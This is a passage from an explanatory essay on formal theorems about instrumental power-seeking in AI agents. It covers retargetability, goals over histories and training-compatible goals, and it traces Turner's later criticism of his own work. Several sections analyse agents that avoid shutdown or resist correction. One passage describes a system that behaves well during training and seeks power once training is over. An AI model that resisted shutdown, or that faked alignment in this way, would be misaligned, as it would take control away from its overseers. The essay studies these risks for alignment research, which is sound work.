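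Gallow replied that he wasn't confident about what agents with random desires would do in this decision. The answer depends on what the description of a world includes. Suppose improving its technology doesn't change how many actions an agent can choose from at each later step, the result of every plan is certain, and the description of each world includes all of the agent's actions. The agent can then reach the same number of worlds after either first step, so neither step is favoured. Better technology gives an advantage only if it makes a wider range of results possible and goals depend on the results of actions.

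### Goals about whole histories

Turner found the same problem when he extended his theorems from rewards for states to goals that rank whole histories. The results depended on whether a history included the agent's actions as well as its observations.

Suppose a robot first decides whether to stay connected to a lamp. At each of the next three steps, it presses a red or a blue button. If the robot is connected, the lamp shows the colour of the button it pressed, and otherwise the lamp stays dark. In each row of the table, the robot's goal gives an independent random value to every possibility of the type listed.

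| What the goal ranks | Possibilities if connected | Possibilities if disconnected | Share of goals that favour staying connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state of the lamp | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The sequence of lamp colours | 8 | 1 | 8/9 |
| The sequence of button presses and lamp colours | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

Many more goals favour staying connected than disconnecting if goals depend only on what the robot sees. This advantage disappears if goals also depend on what the robot does, because a disconnected robot can still press the buttons in eight different orders. We can pair each history in which the robot is connected with the history with the same button presses but a dark lamp. Swapping the values within every pair turns any goal that favours staying connected into one that favours disconnecting, and vice versa, so there are equally many of each.

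The same reasoning applies to shutdown if the model lets the agent keep choosing actions afterwards, even though they have no effect. This may seem an odd way to describe a machine that is switched off. If the model gives it no actions after shutdown, only one history follows and the bias towards survival returns. The reasoning fits better when an agent keeps running but loses its influence over the world.

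An agent can also lose only part of its control. Turner discusses a screen with four pixels and a first action that leaves the agent able to flip only two of them. If the agent flips one pixel at each of three later steps, it can produce 64 sequences of images with full control, but only 8 after that action. Most goals about images would therefore favour keeping full control, but this need not hold for goals that also rank the agent's actions.

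Goals about actions remove the bias because they can reward any behaviour directly. A robot whose only goal is to press red, then blue, then red has no use for a working lamp, more money or better technology. Turner makes a similar point about a program whose only goals are about the text it produces. If nothing in the outside world can expand or restrict what it writes, it has no general reason to write things that would gain it resources.

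Turner accepts that goals drawn uniformly from all possible rankings of histories might not produce instrumental convergence, but he doesn't conclude that it is an illusion, because designers don't choose goals that way. They usually specify something much simpler, such as a score that goes up whenever a certain event occurs, and an agent can often score more by continuing to operate. He also thinks goals that avoid instrumental aims are much easier to write if they can refer to actions and not only to states. Valuing shutdown above everything else is one such goal that refers only to states, but he found it hard to think of many others.

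But designers may have good reasons to use goals that refer to actions. One commenter on Turner's work suggested a goal that gives a history a value of 0 if the agent ever disables its off switch, and otherwise gives it a positive value that depends only on the final state. An agent with this goal would have no reason to disable the switch itself, even if doing so would let it reach a much better final state.

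The same commenter pointed out that even complete histories omit what would have happened if people had tried to stop a machine, which partly determines whether they control it. If they never try, two machines can have identical histories even though only one of them would have obeyed. A goal that ranks only what actually happens must rank these two cases equally, so it can't directly depend on whether people have control.

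Turner later became much more critical of his early work for a different reason. In May 2023 he added a note to his article *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He no longer thought it realistically described the role reward functions play in training.

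## Agents that do not maximise reward

The formula for POWER uses the best possible policy, even if the agent could never find it. As Turner and colleagues point out, anyone buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as having the power to win. This problem arises when the result is fixed but hidden, as with scratch cards. If the numbers are drawn after the sale, the transition probabilities already include the randomness of the draw, and even the best policy rarely wins.

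### POWER for an agent with limited knowledge

To repair the formula, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the policy the agent would actually follow. They write this as a function, pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and gives a policy. Informally, it is the best policy the agent knows about. POWER then becomes

POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ) · E[V_pol(s′, γ)]

where s′ is the state that follows the agent's first action, and V_pol is the discounted reward the agent collects from there by following its own policy. If that policy is always optimal, this equals the original POWER.

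We can picture their example as a choice between two halls. The agent has an enormous number of actions (1 followed by ten billion zeros), half of which lead to the left hall and half to the right. In the left hall, half the actions lead to one final outcome and half to a second. In the right hall, one action leads to a third outcome, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trial and error will soon know how to reach the first, second and fifth outcomes, but it will almost certainly never find the two actions that lead to the third and fourth.

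With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, the values are as follows.

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER in the left hall | POWER in the right hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach three outcomes | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five outcomes | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The random agent's behaviour doesn't depend on its goal, so it gets the average reward of a single outcome. An agent that knows three outcomes gets the highest of three rewards and seeks power by going left, while a fully informed agent gets the highest of five and seeks power by going right.

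Under the original definition, a perfectly patient agent can never expect to gain POWER, but an imperfect agent can gain power by learning. In this example, its POWER at the start rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and then to 5/6, even though the environment stays the same. But knowledge helps only if the agent uses it well. An agent that knew three outcomes and always chose the one that ranked lowest under its goal would have a POWER of 1/4, less than if it acted at random.

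Calculating this quantity for a real system requires knowing what the system would do under many different goals. This is hard to find out for a program that learned its behaviour from one reward function and doesn't take another as an input. We could retrain it with a different reward function, but we would then be studying the training process as well as the program.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a parameter and produces a decision, from a simple rule to a whole course of training. The parameter could be a reward function or anything else we can reshuffle. They conclude that the earlier theorems depend on how easily changing the parameter redirects the decision, not on whether the decision is optimal.

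One example is a procedure that plays Pac-Man using a number from 1 to 6. If the number is 1, Pac-Man goes to the ghost and dies. Otherwise, he goes to the fruit. The procedure has no reward function and optimises nothing, but changing the number from 1 to any of the other five makes Pac-Man survive instead of die.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as death and fruit. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if some reshuffling turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. It is retargetable n times over if, for each orbit of settings, there are n reshufflings that meet three conditions:

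- Each of them turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
- The new settings all belong to the range of settings under consideration.
- No two of them ever produce the same new setting.

As with swapped rewards, each orbit then provably contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 5, with five settings leading to fruit and one to death.

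The condition about the range matters because designers may rule out many settings in advance. If they would only use reward functions that rank the ghost highest, every swap produces a function they would never use, and the theorem gives no reason to expect survival. The last condition prevents double counting. Suppose the number runs from 1 to 4, and both 1 and 2 lead to the ghost. We can redirect the procedure by swapping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, or by swapping 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Both reshufflings produce the same two settings, 3 and 4, so survival is only as common as death.

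A procedure that always goes to the ghost is not retargetable, because no setting changes its decision. A procedure that picks an outcome at random is trivially retargetable, because it never favours death over fruit and so there is nothing to redirect.

The number n can be very large when one set of outcomes is much bigger than the other. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player who leaves the first room can reach far more final screens than one who stays, because the screen shows the player's surroundings, score and items. Suppose 10 of the possible final screens don't require leaving and 5,000 do. If the player aims for the final screen with the highest reward, at least 500 times as many reshufflings lead the player to a screen that requires leaving as to one that doesn't.

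An agent's tendency to stay alive can depend on whether a parameter redirects its actions or their results. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a game in which the player dies unless the first move is down. If rewards are attached to the five possible moves, most ways of reshuffling them favour another move, and the player dies. If rewards are attached to later outcomes, most reshufflings favour staying alive, so the player goes down. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but less useful for getting an agent to complete tasks.

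### Which procedures qualify

In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli prove that many procedures qualify when one set of options contains several relabelled copies of another. They illustrate this with Pac-Man's three outcomes, which have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability of survival for several procedures. A satisficer here picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so it strongly favours better outcomes.

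| Procedure | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Picks the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann chooser | 0.007 | 0.993 | nearly 1 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Picks at random | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The average is the same in every row because none of these procedures treats an outcome differently because of its name. If we give all the arrangements equal weight, each of the three outcomes comes up a third of the time, and two of them involve survival. A perfect maximiser therefore survives no more often, on average, than an agent that chooses at random. Optimisation does change how closely survival depends on the agent's values.

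An agent that chooses an outcome at random still needs skill to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. A player who pressed random buttons might never reach the fruit.

The satisficer also shows how weak the theorem's guarantee can be. It strictly favours survival in only two of the six arrangements, those in which death is worth 0. In the other four, it is as likely to die as to survive. The theorem still holds because ties do not count and no arrangement makes the satisficer favour death.

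More generally, Turner and Tadepalli's result covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. It also covers some versions of quantilising, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to maximising. A quantiliser ranks its plans and picks at random from the top few per cent. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for a quantiliser that starts with every plan equally likely, and conjecture that it also holds if each plan in the larger set starts out at least as likely as any plan in the smaller one. A quantiliser that strongly favoured shutdown from the start would meet neither condition.

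### An agent that learns

The worked example of learning uses the five possible opening moves of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Each move has a fixed reward, which the agent doesn't know at first, and the agent has 100 trials. In most trials it makes the move with the highest estimated reward so far, but with probability ε it explores by trying another. The agent learns a move's reward exactly after trying it once. After training, it always makes the move with the highest estimate.

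If going down has the highest reward, the agent learns to go down with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰. This bound is about 92% when ε is 0.1, and higher when the agent explores more. If we swap the reward for going down with the reward for jumping, the agent will probably learn to jump. The same is true of the other three moves, and the four swaps produce four different reward functions. So the reshufflings of the rewards that train the agent to favour one of the other moves outnumber those that train it to favour going down by at least four to one.

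The result depends on exploration. Suppose an agent never explores, starts with an estimate of 1 for going down and 0 for everything else, and faces rewards that are all positive. It will go down every time, however we reshuffle the rewards.

Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar failure in a real learning algorithm. The version of DQN that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015 explores too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no reward for items in other rooms can make it leave. They then consider an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. If it stays in the first room to collect a key because keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two values will make it leave to get a sword. An agent that always found the best combination would leave in either case, because it could collect both. The swap therefore changes behaviour only if the algorithm can reach the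 sword but overlooks the option of taking both.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate from examples like these that better training methods will be more retargetable. A method is useful largely because it can train an agent for whatever task its users choose. They expect that sufficiently advanced training would produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world for most reward functions. This prediction goes well beyond the theorem, because it assumes that different reward functions would give an agent different internal goals.

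The theorem counts settings of the training process but does not establish which ones designers will use, so Thorstad's objection to counting reshuffled values applies here too.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that training does not rule out. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training and represent this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the designers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal.

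Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour in training fits both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else. It never visited these states in training, so its training behaviour doesn't show how it values them. If a goal compatible with that behaviour makes shutdown optimal, they swap the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. The resulting goal favours avoiding shutdown and is still compatible with the agent's training behaviour. If there are n states the agent can keep returning to and it is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the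 compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, leaving aside goals under which it is indifferent.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off now or go to one of three rooms and stay there. It assigns the values 100, 3, 2 and 1, in some order, to being off and the three rooms, and γ is 0.9. The robot collects a room's value at every step, so staying there earns ten times that value, but it collects the value of shutdown only once. It therefore switches itself off only if shutdown has the value 100, which happens in 6 of the 24 possible orders. It avoids shutdown in the other three quarters, which is exactly the share that the theorem guarantees.

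The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent receives the value of shutdown only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, by contrast, an agent in a terminal state keeps receiving that state's reward. The table compares the two assumptions for the robot.

| Values in some order | Arrangements in which it avoids shutdown, if shutdown counts once | Arrangements in which it avoids shutdown, if shutdown counts at every step |
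|---|---|---|
| 100, 3, 2, 1 | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 24 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| −4, −3, −2, −1 | 0 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

When rewards are negative, an agent does better by taking one penalty for shutting down than by taking a penalty at every step in a room. Krakovna and Kramar exclude this case by assuming that no reward is negative. Their other simplifying assumptions include a finite environment, a high discount rate, and no way back from the new situation to the states the agent saw in training.

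The swaps also seem to require that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training. Suppose a robot always turned left in training and never saw the room on the right. If a swap gives that room a huge value, turning left is no longer optimal, so the new goal doesn't fit the robot's training.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with it. The CoinRun agent is some evidence against this. Countless reward functions are compatible with its training but give arbitrary values to levels where the coin has moved. An agent with one of those goals might have gone anywhere, but the CoinRun agent went where the coin had always been. If training favours simple goals like this, predicting how an agent will respond to shutdown requires knowing which simple goals training favours.

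### Turner's criticism of his own framework

In a 2022 essay, Turner questioned whether trained agents aim at reward. Turner and Tadepalli summarise his argument in a footnote. During training, reward determines how the learning algorithm adjusts a neural network, and so affects how the network will behave in new situations. But this doesn't ensure that the trained network will try to maximise reward, especially in situations unlike its training. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for practising the piano may come to love music, or applause, or neither, and we can't tell which by working out what would earn the most praise.

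If this is right, we can't predict what a trained agent will do by finding the optimal policy for its training reward. Turner had drawn much stronger conclusions in his thesis, submitted in May 2022. He wrote that his theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with ours. He also put the chance that misaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, though he didn't base that figure on the theorems alone.

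An online critic had already told Turner that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. Under the optimal policy for human reproductive success, the critic argued, people would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information, but that doesn't help predict how they actually behave. Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, and that it makes sense to study a simplified case first. The critic answered that those proofs don't cover the neural networks used in practice, and that a simplified model can mislead if it describes something fundamentally different from what it is supposed to explain.

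Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that the critic had been right, and that Turner's failure to listen had made his work much less useful. He thinks *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* makes a serious mistake in treating reward as the agent's aim, and that his paper with Tadepalli makes the same mistake to a lesser degree. By September 2024 he was much less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning advanced AI.

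He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan according to their own values. For example, an agent might compare plans by how many diamonds it expects each to produce. We would then reshuffle the agent's internal values instead of the reward function its designers used. Someone would still have to show that a trained network makes decisions this way and identify its values.

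### How far training pushes towards the optimum

Optimal policies can be informative even if training doesn't produce perfect agents. Turner and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, is meant to bring their behaviour closer to the optimum. A small shortfall may make little difference. Suppose a very patient agent in the candy environment can't distinguish average rewards that differ by less than 0.1, and chooses at random between candy and waiting when they are that close. If rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, it waits about 66% of the time, compared with 67% for a perfect agent.

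Turner and Tadepalli conjecture more generally that if a decision procedure gets closer and closer to one that tends to seek power, it will show the same tendency after some finite time. The conjecture is unproved and doesn't specify how long this would take.

The online critic thought the course of training matters more than where it would end up. If developers trained a randomly initialised network on a random reward function, it might soon get stuck and never form anything like a goal. Networks might also learn rules of conduct much more easily than they learn to plan for outcomes, in which case they could score well on almost any reward function without seeking power. Turner agreed that the course of training was an important factor.

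*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training might favour power-seeking even if the agent never becomes optimal. It considers AI systems with human-level general abilities that have already developed ambitious goals in conflict with ours. Such a system would behave well, and so earn high rewards, as long as it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. Training would then reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. Once the system recognised that training was over, it would seek power more openly.

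This argument doesn't require the agent to value reward for its own sake, so Turner's later criticism doesn't defeat it. But it assumes an agent that already has ambitious, conflicting goals and understands its own training, and the theorems give no reason to expect either. The critic's suggestion about rules of conduct directly challenges that assumption.

More recent formal work leaves this disagreement open. Tarsney assumes less about the environment than Turner and colleagues do, but his agents still maximise expected utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that Krakovna and Kramar replace one idealisation, that the agent is optimal, with another, that it learns some goal compatible with its training. The paper also leaves open the empirical question of whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.
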